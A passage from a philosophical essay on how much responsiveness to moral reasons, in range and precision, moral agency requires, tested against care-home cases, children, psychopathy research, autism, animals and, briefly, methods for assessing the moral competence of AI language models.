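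Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, objects that Brink's account does not capture the moral relevance of not knowing that an action is wrong. Suppose two managers, equally competent and under equally little pressure, give all the Christmas shifts to staff without children. One knows this is unfair, and the other has never thought about it. If they had the same opportunity to avoid the wrong, it seems they should be equally to blame, but many people would blame the ignorant manager less. A defender of fair opportunity could reply that ignorance reduces opportunity, or that she should have thought about it. The objection concerns how much she is to blame. Her ignorance does not suggest that she is too unresponsive to be a moral agent, since she may see the unfairness as soon as somebody mentions it.

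A more serious difficulty is that fairness might require a threshold so high that nobody could reach it. Hieronymi (2019) examines an argument for this conclusion. Responsible people are vulnerable to demands and sanctions, which are fair only if people have an adequate opportunity to avoid them. But our history and environment produce our thoughts and conduct, which seems to rule out an adequate opportunity. If the argument works, better responsiveness will not help, because even the most perceptive manager owes her perceptiveness to her history. Defenders of a threshold therefore have to say that having a capacity can be an adequate opportunity, whatever produced it.

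Fairness also does not yield a single level, because a harsher response is fair only if the person has a greater capacity. It may be fair to reproach a manager who could have resisted a spiteful impulse only with great difficulty, but unfair to end her career.

### Ordinary adults, roles and stakes

Philosophers also test a proposed threshold against ordinary adults. Almost everyone agrees that they are moral agents, so a threshold that excludes most of them is probably too high. Semler uses this test against a definition by Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor, who require moral agents to understand the fabric of moral life in a "holistic, integrated, and richly embodied sense". Most people may not understand morality this deeply. They often rely on intuition and find their moral judgements confusing, and even philosophers struggle to produce a fully coherent ethical view.

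This test sets only an upper limit on the threshold. The threshold must lie at or below the level of the least responsive ordinary adults, but it could be much lower. We should read Gudmunsen's standard of rough equivalence to typical humans in the same way, because if "typical" meant average, about half of all adults would fall short.

An adult's responsiveness can also vary with circumstances. The philosopher Manuel Vargas allows for this in *Building Better Beings* (2013) by assessing people's responsiveness to a particular kind of moral consideration in a particular kind of circumstance. They must be able to detect the consideration and govern themselves by it in a suitable proportion of relevantly similar situations. What counts as suitable depends on which standard would best help people become and remain responsive to moral considerations.

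Suppose the suitable proportion is 50%. A manager responds properly to need in 70% of cases in a normal week, but in only 20% when half the staff are off sick. She is then a responsible agent with respect to need in a normal week but not in a crisis. This fits how we excuse people under extreme pressure, but it would be odd if she stopped being a moral agent whenever half her staff were sick. We can avoid this by using Vargas's standard to decide what she is responsible for, and a more stable threshold to decide whether she is a moral agent at all.

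We expect different things of people in different roles. A care home can demand that its manager notice when a resident has become withdrawn, but it could not demand this of someone delivering the milk. Still, a manager who fails to notice may simply be bad at her job. We use a high threshold for a role to decide whom to appoint, and a person can fall far below it and still be as much a moral agent as anyone else.

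When more is at stake, we should require more responsiveness to moral reasons before trusting someone. A care home, for example, should require more of a worker before putting her in charge of residents' medicines than before letting her choose the biscuits. But it does not follow that blaming her for a serious wrong requires more responsiveness than blaming her for a trivial one. If anything, serious wrongs such as poisoning a resident are easier to recognise, so someone who misses subtler forms of unfairness may still be responsible for serious wrongs.

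### A minimum on each axis

A single threshold for overall responsiveness would let strength on one axis make up for almost any weakness on the other. Suppose that an agent needs an average of at least 0.5 for range and precision. An agent that responds only to promises, with a range of 0.1 and a precision of 0.95, passes with an average of 0.525. An agent that reacts to every kind of reason, but at random, has a range of 1 and a precision of 0, so it also passes, with an average of exactly 0.5. A separate minimum on each axis, such as 0.3, would exclude both agents.

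A threshold for the product of the two scores would also exclude these extreme cases, but a very precise agent could still qualify with a range far below that of any ordinary adult.

Moral agency requires a minimum range of responsiveness partly because moral reasons compete. A manager who responds only to promises may know exactly when a promise is valid and when it has lapsed. But if she has promised Ben time off, and Ana's child needs an operation and only Ben can cover for Ana, the manager will keep her promise because she cannot see that Ana's need outweighs it. It would be unfair to demand that she break it. We could hold her responsible when only a promise is at stake, but she could not tell which cases those are.

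Moral agency requires a minimum of precision because an agent that cannot tell when a reason is present, or which of two reasons is stronger, cannot use a wide range. Fischer and Ravizza's requirement of regular receptivity amounts to a minimum of precision in recognising reasons. They require very little range, while Gudmunsen requires a sufficient range but tolerates imprecision. Full moral agency seems to require both regular receptivity and a sufficient range, together with a capacity to act on moral reasons of several kinds.

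No argument yields exact figures for these minimums, and 0.3 is only an illustration. As long as testers disagree about how to score range and precision, a line between 0.29 and 0.31 will have no significance of its own. Comparisons with agents whose status is clear are more useful. If an agent's range and precision are both at least as great as those of some ordinary adult, it seems responsive enough for moral agency, though it may lack something else that moral agency requires.

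### Acting wrongly and being held responsible

The threshold for doing wrong may be lower than the threshold for being responsible for it, which is why Semler separates deontic from responsible moral agents. Lennie in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, an example Semler takes from McKenna, falls between the two thresholds. Lennie has a serious cognitive impairment. He kills animals and eventually a person without explicitly intending to, and he knows to some extent that he has done something wrong. Semler thinks that Lennie's actions are wrong but that he is not responsible for them.

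A lion that kills a gazelle falls below both thresholds. It acts intentionally, but it has no grasp of wrongness, and we do not expect it to obey a rule against killing. Semler thinks that moral agents differ from the lion in having moral concepts, because it would be unfair to hold agents to moral standards they had no concepts to understand. An agent needs only a minimal grasp of these concepts. It must be able to apply one such as "wrong" and have some idea of what falls within the moral domain, but it does not need a complete or correct view of morality.

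Semler connects each of the further requirements for responsible agency to a traditional condition. Responsiveness to moral reasons corresponds to the condition that people have control over what they do, and moral understanding to the condition that they know what they are doing. Following the philosopher Alison Hills, Semler takes moral understanding to be a grasp of how a moral claim relates to the reasons that make it true. Someone could recognise, weigh and act on moral reasons by following a rulebook, as people follow instructions for building furniture, without understanding why the reasons matter. An agent with moral understanding can explain its decisions and apply its moral concepts in new situations.

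A deontic moral agent may need only a narrow range and little precision. If Lennie knows only that hurting living things is bad, and has little idea how bad, this seems to be enough for his actions to be wrong. A responsible moral agent must connect different reasons and handle new cases, which takes considerably more range and precision.

One could object that there is only one kind of moral agency, which Lennie has to a low degree. Semler accepts that the underlying capacities come in degrees and that the boundaries are vague, but replies that being open to judgements of right and wrong is all or nothing. Others might suspect that we call actions like Lennie's wrong only to teach the agent to do better. Semler points out that we also call them wrong when we know that the agent cannot learn from it.

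Semler's treatment of Huckleberry Finn is less persuasive. Huck protects Jim, who has escaped from slavery, although his upbringing has convinced him that he ought to turn Jim in. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly holds that Huck responds to the features that make his action right. Semler agrees that Huck is responsive to moral reasons, but denies that he is praiseworthy, because he lacks sufficient moral understanding. Semler finds this lack of understanding unsurprising in a teenager, but many people would admire an adult who did the same thing with the same divided mind. Perhaps moral understanding matters more for some kinds of praise and blame than for others.

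Nailer (2022), in *Moral Agency*, a master's thesis at the University of Adelaide, also proposes two levels, but puts praise and blame at the lower one. Nailer argues that each account of moral agency links certain abilities to certain actions and to the responses those actions warrant. "Basic" moral agents can act out of good or ill will, which requires desires about other people's mental states. They can deserve praise and blame, understood as attitudes rather than punishments. "Flexible" moral agents can also guide their behaviour by moral reasons, which requires beliefs about which actions are desirable. We can expect them to justify what they do and to try to become better people.

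Nailer's basic agents can be blameworthy, while Semler's deontic agents can do wrong but cannot be blameworthy for it. The disagreement is partly about what blame involves. Lennie may be open to blame if blaming him just means thinking badly of any ill will in what he did, but probably not if it means holding him to account and expecting him to answer for himself.

Semler argues that, because there are two thresholds, a wrong can occur for which nobody is responsible. If someone who is only a deontic moral agent has the job of distributing welfare benefits and does so unfairly, nobody is responsible for that wrong, although whoever appointed them has committed a separate one. By contrast, a giraffe in charge of a bank's security could walk off with the money without leaving such a gap in responsibility, because giraffes cannot steal.

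### The case for a lower standard

*Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021) argues that even responsible moral agency requires only the capacity to behave reliably in accordance with moral norms, not responsiveness to moral reasons as such. Gogoshin places this capacity partway along a spectrum that ends in moral autonomy, where moral reasons themselves motivate the agent. On this view, a robot that reliably followed moral rules, if anyone could build one, would be a responsible agent and a member of the moral community.

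Gogoshin follows P. F. Strawson in treating our practices of praise and blame as a guide to what responsibility is. Gogoshin thinks that we praise and blame mainly in response to behaviour, because we cannot observe one another's reasons. We seldom ask someone who has done the right thing why they did it, and when we ask a wrongdoer, we often get a rationalisation.

Blame also shapes behaviour without directly making people more sensitive to moral reasons. Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to see the end of a match, and his friend resents it. Breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the friend had never found out, so the resentment is not what made it wrong. But because the man dislikes being resented, it gives him an additional, non-moral reason to keep his next promise. To learn from blame in this way, he needs to be sensitive only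 to what other people think of him.

Gogoshin argues that if our practices demand and produce only reliable behaviour, a higher standard would exclude many people who already belong to the moral community. Many adults whom we treat as responsible may not be sufficiently responsive to moral reasons, and may follow the rules because of legal and social penalties instead. A lower standard would also be enough for morality in Strawson's minimal sense, the observance of rules that make society possible.

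Gogoshin may give too much weight to our inability to see people's reasons. The manager who gave Chloe lighter weeks because Chloe complained looked fair for a while, but colleagues would think less of the manager if they discovered that she had been responding to the complaints. Gogoshin accepts that we value acting for moral reasons, and says only that our practices cannot track it well enough. But colleagues can often find out what the manager is responding to by waiting for a week in which Chloe has worked many nights and has not complained. We should be cautious in judging people's reasons because they are hard to identify, but this difficulty does not show that our standards leave them out.

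The standard also depends on what "reliably" covers. A night worker who treats residents well only to avoid disapproval will be less careful at four in the morning, when nobody is watching. If reliable behaviour includes what she does then, she fails the standard, as will most people who depend entirely on approval. If it includes only what others can see, the standard is very low.

In one respect, Gogoshin's standard is higher than Fischer and Ravizza's. Gogoshin holds that adults who consistently violate moral norms lack the capacity for responsible agency, even though we treat them as responsible. A manager who understood every moral reason but ignored nearly all of them for 20 years would pass Fischer and Ravizza's test, which requires only weak reactivity. On Gogoshin's account, she may not be a responsible agent. This brings back the problem that thorough selfishness could become an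 excuse.

A further objection is that blaming a robot would be pointless because it cannot feel guilt or be forgiven. Gogoshin answers with Angela Smith's distinction between being culpable and being an appropriate target of active blame. An agent could be culpable even if actively blaming it would be useless. Gogoshin adds that we already fail to get what we want from blaming some humans, including people struggling with addiction or poverty, and recommends alternative accountability structures, which would compensate such people's victims and help the wrongdoers meet their obligations and develop moral competence.

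The proposals set their thresholds for different purposes.

| Status | What the agent must be able to do | What others may do in response |
|---|---|---|
| Deontic (Semler) | Act intentionally and apply moral concepts | Judge its actions right or wrong |
| Responsible (Semler) | Also respond to moral reasons and understand them | Hold it accountable |
| Basic (Nailer) | Act out of good or ill will | Take an attitude of praise or blame |
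| Flexible (Nailer) | Also guide its behaviour by moral reasons | Expect it to justify its conduct and improve |
| Responsible (Gogoshin) | Behave reliably in accordance with moral norms | Treat it as responsible and as a member of the moral community |

Gogoshin's standard is most convincing as a condition for taking part in social cooperation, where it may matter little why people keep the rules as long as they do, and much less convincing as a condition for deserving blame. The people it would save from exclusion may also qualify for Semler's higher status, which does not require anyone to act for moral reasons every time. Ordinary adults often rationalise and act with bias, but Semler argues that they are generally sensitive to moral features across a wide range of situations and can reason about new ones.

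### Borderline cases

Any threshold will leave some agents whose status is unclear. A home might employ a cleaner, Owen, whose moral understanding has declined since a head injury. The staff could be unsure whether he is a moral agent because they have not seen how he responds to many kinds of moral reasons. More observation would reduce this uncertainty. But even if they knew everything about his responses, they could still be unable to say whether he is responsive enough, because the threshold is vague.

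Law often deals with vagueness by drawing an artificial line, as with the voting age. People's judgement doesn't suddenly improve at that age, but an artificial line is useful when many people have to apply the same rule and inconsistency would be unfair. Staff in a small care home who are dealing with one person can look at the details instead.

When the staff are uncertain about Owen, they should consider the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose that Owen has taken money from a resident's purse, and the home is deciding whether to dismiss him as a punishment. Let p be the probability that he is a responsible agent. If wrongly punishing him would be three times as bad as wrongly excusing him, then punishment is the better choice only if

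p × 1 > (1 − p) × 3

which means that p must be greater than 3/4. The calculation assumes that we can put figures on these costs, and the ratio of three is invented. But a milder response has a lower cost if it is a mistake, so it requires less confidence. Telling Owen that what he did was wrong would do little harm even if he turned out not to understand.

Gogoshin suspects that the line between people who have enough moral competence and those who do not is very blurry, if it exists at all. Drawing it in the wrong place would do less harm if we relied less on blaming people because they deserve it and more on forward-looking measures. Before deciding whether Owen is fully responsible for taking the money, the home could repay the resident, keep purses locked away, and explain to him why people mind losing their money.

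## Children, psychopathy and other human test cases

The care home's staff were unsure about Owen partly because they had seen so few of his responses to moral reasons. Psychologists have tested children and people with psychopathy for decades, so we can check whether requiring a minimum range and a minimum precision leads to believable verdicts about their moral agency. The check is rough because the psychologists were not trying to measure either one.

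### What children can tell apart

A well-known test, which psychologists call the moral/conventional task, asks whether a wrong act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Levy (2014) reports in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three answer reliably for some acts. They say that a child may talk in class if the teacher allows it, but may not hit someone or pull their hair even with permission. The task's name distinguishes conventions, which a teacher can suspend, from moral rules, such as the rule against hurting people.

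The teacher's permission defeats the reason against talking but has no effect on the reason against hitting. A three-year-old who passes the task therefore has some precision. She has shown very little range, since hitting and hair-pulling are both simple physical harms, and she might still not see what is wrong with a humiliating joke or an unfair division of chores. The task also tests only what she recognises, so she may pass it and still pull someone's hair.

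Even so, passing the test may meet part of the requirement for deontic agency, the lower of Semler's two statuses. Semler suggests that having moral concepts plausibly involves at least being able to tell moral norms from conventional ones, and gives toddlers as an example of agents who lack them. Some children seem to acquire these concepts at about age three.

Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development is less favorable to young children. According to the summary in *Promoting a Safe Environment in Our Cities*, they first obey to avoid punishment and then learn to seek rewards. Later they behave well to win approval, and then because laws and rules keep order. Only a minority of adults go on to reason from general principles. On this theory, much of growing up consists of replacing proxies, such as punishment and approval, with moral reasons.

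Kohlberg's stages are hard to reconcile with three-year-olds who think hitting is wrong even if a teacher allows it. The difference probably comes from the questions. In Kohlberg's method, people explain or rank the reasons for a choice, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. A child may understand that hitting hurts long before she can explain well why it is wrong, so the stages may underestimate what young children recognise.

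The evidence suggests that range grows most visibly. Children first respond to simple harms and later come to see promises, fairness and humiliation as reasons too. Precision presumably grows as well, especially in weighing one reason against another, and better impulse control makes older children more reactive to moral reasons. But this is an inference from different tests on different children. Confirming it would require following the same children for years and varying both the kinds of reason and their details.

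A threshold set by comparison with ordinary adults would count some 13-year-olds as responsive enough for moral agency, because they notice and weigh reasons at least as well as the least responsive of those adults. This seems right, since we blame a 13-year-old who torments a classmate, although less than we would blame her teacher for doing the same. But how adults treat children is an unreliable guide to what children can do. Delon (2024) observes in *Letting Animals Off the Hook* that our standards for children depend partly on what they are starting to become. We may ask a five-year-old to apologise before she fully understands why, because apologising is one way to learn.

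### Do psychopaths recognise moral reasons?

Psychopathy is a cluster of traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy and guilt. In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, Sinnott-Armstrong calls the Hare Psychopathy Checklist the best-known way to assess it and says that psychopaths are few but commit a large share of serious crime. The British physician James Prichard wrote of "moral insanity" as early as 1837. Many people still assume that psychopaths cannot tell right from wrong.

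James Blair's 1995 study seemed to confirm this. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes its participants as people in psychiatric hospitals whom the law classed as having Psychopathic Disorder. They struggled to distinguish moral from conventional transgressions. Levy notes that the sample was small and that the errors went in a surprising direction, since participants tended to say that no transgression was acceptable, even with permission. A common explanation is that they lack empathy, and so fail to see that a victim's suffering remains a reason not to hurt her, regardless of who permits it.

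In signal detection terms, these participants had many hits and many false alarms. A hypothetical patient who says "wrong even with permission" about 95% of moral transgressions and 90% of conventional ones would have a d′ of 1.64 − 1.28 = 0.36, which suggests that he can barely tell them apart. But a patient who hopes to impress his doctors has a motive to condemn everything, so he could get the same score even if he knows that talking in class differs from hitting.

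Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to reduce such strategic answers by using a forced choice between the categories. They tested 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy and compared them with one another and with healthy people outside prison. Offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict their performance, but some components of psychopathy helped to explain it, as did factors unrelated to psychopathy, such as IQ.

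The study concluded that there was not enough evidence to infer that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong, which is a more cautious claim than that they do know it. Offenders with similar total psychopathy scores can have different traits, some of which may make moral distinctions harder. Still, the study should carry more weight than Blair's because it used a larger sample and a better-designed task.

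Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. They looked at sacrificial dilemmas and Kohlbergian tests, but not the moral/conventional task. In sacrificial dilemmas, participants decide, for example, whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a train that would kill five people. In Kohlbergian tests, they judge which reasons matter most in a hard case. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with atypical answers to the dilemmas and 0.10 with atypical moral reasoning. Squaring these correlations shows that psychopathy statistically accounts for about 2.6% of the variation in dilemma answers and 1% of the variation in moral reasoning.

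Even these small figures do not directly measure poor precision. Marshall and colleagues coded willingness to sacrifice one person for several as atypical, because earlier work linked psychopathy to such answers. But a convinced utilitarian would give the same answers and deny that they were mistakes. Individual studies of moral reasoning also conflict. One found that psychopathic people gave more weight to threats to their own interests and less to human rights, two found no significant association, and one from 1977 found that psychopathic people scored higher than others.

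"Moral foundations" questionnaires, in which people rate how relevant they find five kinds of concern (harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity), come closer to measuring range. In a separate analysis of 4,294 participants, Marshall and colleagues found preliminary evidence that psychopathic people have a different pattern of concerns. Some of the studies they review found less concern only about harm and fairness, while another found less concern about all five. But someone who gives a concern a low rating may not see it as a reason, or may see it as one and care little about it.

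These tests could also miss a very specific gap. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas do not isolate judgements about causing distress, and reports that psychopathic traits do affect judgement when distress and physical harm are tested separately. If the effect is mainly on judgements about frightening people, a person might recognise that breaking a resident's arm is wrong but see little wrong in terrifying her. An average over many dilemmas could hide such a narrow gap in range.

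Later reviewers have mostly accepted that any general deficit is small. Larsen argues that the meta-analysis is compatible with psychopaths having the same capacity for moral judgement as anyone else, and cites other reviews with similar conclusions. There is therefore little evidence that psychopaths as a group cannot recognise moral reasons. But most of these tests state the relevant facts outright, so they are weaker evidence of what a psychopathic person would notice unprompted.

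### Knowing the rule, seeing the reason and acting on it

If psychopathic people can pass these tests, we need another explanation of why they so often behave badly. Suppose a care worker pinches a resident who annoys him. At least three failures could explain this.

| Failure | What is true of the worker |
|---|---|
| Ignorance of the rule | He does not know that people consider pinching wrong |
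| Failure of receptivity | He knows the rule, but does not see the resident's pain as a reason against pinching her |
| Failure of reactivity | He sees her pain as a reason not to pinch her, and does it anyway |

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), as described by Marshall and colleagues, compared psychopathic offenders with non-psychopathic and healthy people and found that all three groups gave similar answers to sacrificial dilemmas. They concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care enough to act accordingly, which would be a failure of reactivity. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) reported a similar split among French university students. Those with strong psychopathic traits differed in what they said they would choose to do, but not in what they judged acceptable.

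What people choose in hypothetical cases is weak evidence of how they would act, and they can give correct moral verdicts without being receptive to moral reasons. A worker who says that pinching is wrong may only be giving the answer he has learned is expected. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that addressed this problem by asking some online participants in the United States whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others whether society would. Its results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ from other people both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

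Semler describes the psychopath as someone who knows that certain actions are wrong but does not see morally relevant features as giving him reasons. Sinnott-Armstrong similarly calls psychopathy a disorder of moral appreciation. These descriptions may well fit some people, but we cannot tell how many by testing their verdicts alone. To find out, researchers could vary the resident's pain while holding constant the rule, the chance of getting caught and the expected answer. If nothing the worker says or does changes with her pain, he is probably following the rule as a proxy.

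### Excuse or blame

In earlier work, Levy argued that psychopaths are excused because they lack the moral knowledge needed to control their actions in the light of moral reasons. The newer studies make this hard to maintain for psychopaths in general. *Psychopaths and blame* therefore argues that even if psychopaths understand what morality requires, their actions do not have the right kind of content to justify full blame.

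One of its arguments concerns how a person learned what morality requires. Suppose the worker learned not to pinch residents the same way he learned not to park in the ambulance bay, without ever appreciating what it is to hurt someone. When he pinches a resident, he breaks a rule that he knows other people take seriously. A worker with ordinary empathy who did the same would knowingly make someone suffer, which Levy considers a different and worse act.

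Levy also argues that only persons can suffer some harms, and that nobody can intend such a harm without understanding what makes being a person valuable. Psychopaths may lack part of this understanding because they are poor at imagining themselves in the past and the future. This could reduce their blame for ruining someone's life plans, but it seems less relevant to their blame for pinching someone.

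The philosopher Matthew Talbert defends blaming psychopaths. He holds that a psychopath who can weigh reasons and who counts a resident's pain as no reason to stop shows a disregard for her that she can fairly resent, even if he was unable to see that her pain counts. *Moral Appraisal for Everyone* attributes related views to Scanlon, Arpaly and Elizabeth Harman. For Harman, an action is blameworthy if it results from caring too little about what in fact matters morally.

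The two sides disagree about whether someone can disregard a reason that he is unable to appreciate. A lion does not treat a gazelle with contempt, because it has no view about what the gazelle's interests are worth. The worker, by contrast, knows that the resident objects, considers whether to stop, and decides that her objection does not count. It seems reasonable for her to resent this even if he could not have decided otherwise. It is less clear that we can fairly demand that he respond to her pain if he cannot see it as a reason. Talbert's argument therefore works better for resentment than for kinds of blame that hold someone to a demand, where the case for excuse is stronger.

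If the worker does see her pain as a reason and merely does not care, the case for excusing him is much weaker. He is like Paul, who preferred the football to ringing Dan. To excuse him, we would need more evidence that he could not act on the reasons he sees than the fact that he does not act on them.

A diagnosis of psychopathy is not enough to determine whether someone is responsible. US law normally treats psychopathic offenders as criminally responsible. *Legal Responsibility*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook, argues that impaired emotional capacities could entitle at least some of them to an excuse, and proposes that courts decide case by case. Individual decisions are slow and expensive, but they fit the evidence that people with the same total score on a psychopathy checklist can differ widely in which moral reasons they recognise.

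### Huckleberry Finn

Huck presents nearly the opposite problem, since his conduct is better than his moral opinions. He helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that it is wrong to help him. Semler withholds praise because Huck lacks moral understanding. Arpaly praises him because she thinks people deserve moral praise for a right action if they do it for the reasons that make it right. On her view, a desire to do whatever is right is not enough to deserve praise, and Huck can deserve it without that desire.

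Huck would do badly in the interview that Fischer and Ravizza propose. Asked whether Jim's wish to be free is a reason to help him, he might say that Jim belongs to someone else and that helping him is stealing. Huck's helping Jim anyway challenges the claim that an agent can react only to reasons it recognises. Either his sympathy counts as a way of recognising that Jim is a person with a claim to freedom, or he is responding to a proxy for that reason.

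We can find out by varying the case. If Huck would also help a stranger escape from slavery, he is probably responding to what slavery does to people. If he would help only Jim, and would just as readily hide Jim after a murder, he is responding to friendship. Friendship can be a moral reason, but it is not the main reason Jim should be free. Huck's single decision fits both explanations, so Arpaly's verdict depends on a fuller account of what moves him.

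*Moral Appraisal for Everyone* offers a more graded judgement. Huck has ordinary moral capacities, but given the society he lives in, nobody could reasonably expect him to know that helping Jim is right, so he deserves praise for doing it anyway. He might have deserved more praise if he had known it was right, and his mistaken beliefs might have partly excused him if he had turned Jim in. This seems better than withholding praise altogether. Semler's concern about understanding is more persuasive as a reason not to rely on Huck next time, when the person who needs help may be someone he dislikes.

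### Blind to one kind of injustice

Huck's neighbours had mostly ordinary moral capacities too. Many presumably kept their promises, cared for their children and felt guilty about their lies, yet saw nothing wrong with slavery. A more everyday example is a care home manager in 1955 who notices every unfairness between men but never considers a woman for deputy. Her range leaves out this injustice, and we need to know whether she lacks the capacity to see it or has the capacity but does not use it.

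If she has the capacity and merely fails to use it, a fairly small prompt should get her to use it. If a colleague asks whether she would pass over a man with the same record, and she is embarrassed and changes her mind, she already had the capacity. She probably also has it if she gets angry when the subject comes up or avoids reading the women's applications, since people seldom try so hard to avoid a reason they cannot see.

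The manager may instead listen patiently and find the question baffling. If she came to see the injustice only after a year of argument and of working with a good female deputy, it would be misleading to say that she had the capacity to respond to it all along. She had only the capacity to learn to respond to it, just as someone who doesn't yet speak Spanish may be able to learn it.

In either version she is far above any plausible threshold for moral agency, but how much we should blame her remains open. *Moral Appraisal for Everyone* describes a dispute about this. Gideon Rosen holds that people must inform themselves about what bears on their conduct, and reflect more when they meet serious criticism, know that opinions differ, or sense a tension in their own views. A 1950s sexist could do all this and still believe he was acting well, and Rosen would then not blame him for acting on that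 belief.

William FitzPatrick thinks this is too lenient, because we can reasonably expect people to question even the common beliefs of their circle. *Moral Appraisal for Everyone* agrees, and adds that anyone deliberating today has a good reason to do so, since past societies were badly wrong about slavery and women's rights, and some of their best-educated members defended slavery in writing. The manager could have learned part of this lesson in 1955, when slavery was already widely condemned. But she would still have had to suspect that her views about women were similarly mistaken, which is harder than it looks in hindsight. It seems fair to blame her somewhat, and a manager who behaves the same way today much more.

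### Reasons an agent can be expected to notice

*Moral Appraisal for Everyone* proposes that praise and blame depend on whether people respond to the moral reasons they can reasonably be expected to respond to, given their capacities, their information and the stakes. It develops this view through the case of Mike, an imaginary autistic man who cares about other people's well-being and believes that knowing the truth is always good for them. He struggles to predict when a remark will hurt someone. When friends explain afterwards, he tries to be charitable, but finds it hard to believe that hurt feelings could matter more than something true and relevant.

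Mike often fails to notice that a remark will hurt, and he gives the hurt too little weight even when people tell him about it. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder hold that autism is morally neutral, and that an autistic person who cares about the right things can be fully virtuous. Their view easily accounts for Mike's failures to notice, but it accounts less well for how little weight he gives to hurt he knows about, because he does not fully share the concern that the view requires.

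The evidence is weak for some philosophers' conclusion that autistic people lack full moral agency because they lack a certain kind of empathy. Autistic people can typically tell moral from conventional wrongs, and Temple Grandin, who is autistic, has worked to make slaughterhouses more humane, which reflects a deep moral commitment. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett argues that empathy is one of several ways to find out what matters morally. Someone who lacks this empathy can instead study facial cues, learn rules or ask people they trust, much as a cook who cannot taste salt can follow a recipe.

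Suppose Mike asks a wise friend what to do, and the friend happens to give bad advice. *Moral Appraisal for Everyone* argues that Mike is not to blame, because he knew his limits and did the best he could. It contrasts him with Scrooge, a company director who hires ethicists and follows their advice only because a good reputation will raise profits. Scrooge could easily care about his overworked staff, so we can expect him to.

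A threshold for moral agency has to require some actual responsiveness to moral reasons, so it should not depend on what we can reasonably expect of an agent. If it did, the care home's cat would pass without noticing any moral reasons, because nobody expects it to notice them. Reasonable expectations are better suited to judging what a moral agent is to blame for. They also matter in testing, because we should give people the facts in a form they can take in. A test that relied on facial expressions could make Mike's range look narrower than it is.

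Following advice raises a further problem. If a friend tells Mike that a colleague will feel humiliated if he speaks, and he keeps quiet for her sake, he has responded to her humiliation. If the friend tells him only that keeping quiet is right, it is mostly the friend who has recognised the reason. But Mike still decided to ask, chose someone reliable and acted on the answer, which takes a good deal of moral responsiveness. We should probably credit him for this without counting every reason his friend can see as part of his own range.

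The same work compares Mike with Bonnie, an imaginary psychopath who has memorised which acts people consider wrong. She takes the first taxi at a rank although a pregnant woman urgently needs to get to hospital, because nothing she has memorised covers the situation. *Moral Appraisal for Everyone* excuses her for this, but not if she murders the woman to relieve her boredom. Bonnie knows that almost everyone condemns murder and should admit that they may be right, and she has very little to gain from taking the risk that they are.

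This is a sensible distinction, but the argument about murder assumes that a chance of doing something terribly wrong can matter to Bonnie. If moral wrongness doesn't matter to her, it is unclear why a risk of it should. She clearly has a reason to avoid prison, and we can expect her to act on it, but that reason is self-interested.

*Moral Appraisal for Everyone* also argues that if Bonnie's limitations put her beyond moral assessment, Mike's should too, because they have the same structure and hers are only more general. We have a reason to reject this inference, because the two differ in range. Mike has a gap concerning hurt feelings but responds to many other moral reasons, while Bonnie, as described, responds to none directly. How general a limitation is can therefore decide which side of the threshold someone falls on. Excluding people from the moral community is still a serious step.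 We build ramps for wheelchair users instead of shutting them out, and that comparison is a good reason to look for ways to help people like Mike take part.

### Animals

An animal may respond to only one or two kinds of moral reason. Delon describes a dog that dragged an injured dog off a busy road in Chile, and an elephant called Grace that tried to help the dying matriarch of another family. The philosopher Mark Rowlands argues that such animals can act for moral reasons, because they can be moved by emotions that track how bad another creature's distress is. He calls them moral subjects but not moral agents, because they do not understand what makes an action right or wrong.

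We could test the Chilean dog as we tested the manager. If it would also drag a companion sleeping safely on a lawn, it may be responding to limp bodies and not to danger or distress. If it helps only when another dog is in trouble, it responds with some precision to one reason. It would still know nothing of promises or fairness, and we have no grounds for thinking it could weigh a competing claim.

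Delon thinks Rowlands's middle category is unstable. If an animal needs so little to act for a moral reason, it may also need very little to be responsible, especially on theories that base responsibility on the good or ill will an action shows. If responsibility requires reflection and control, it is unclear why acting for a moral reason should not require them too. One possible reply is that responsibility requires responsiveness to a minimum range of moral reasons. The dog might really respond to its companion's distress and still fall far short of responsibility, because it cannot tell when something else matters more. Someone who thinks good will alone is enough for praise will not accept this reply.

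Crediting animals with too much moral agency could also harm them. Delon cites research in which people granted less moral standing to animals they saw as harmful, whatever they thought of the animals' intelligence or capacity to suffer. Farmers who already regard wolves as a nuisance might treat them worse if they also thought the wolves were wicked.

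## How range and precision are tested in AI systems

Researchers who test AI systems mostly state the morally relevant facts outright, as do those who test children and psychopathic offenders. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that the vast majority used ready-made scenarios that highlight the morally relevant facts. The papers also focused more on a model's verdict than on its reasoning. A language model that gives Ana the night off may have weighed her claim against Ben's, or it may just have learned that people with sick children usually win such arguments.

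In a 2026 *Nature* roadmap, Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is the capacity to give them for appropriate reasons. They worry that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls their "facsimile problem". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two more difficulties from the roadmap. Moral judgement depends on many interacting considerations, which makes range hard to test. A model can also answer from several incompatible moral standpoints, so one good answer is weak evidence of the model's precision.

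### Picking out what matters

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six language models with people on twelve short cases. For each case, each model and person listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached an overall judgement and said what further information would help. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs, without knowing who or what had written them.

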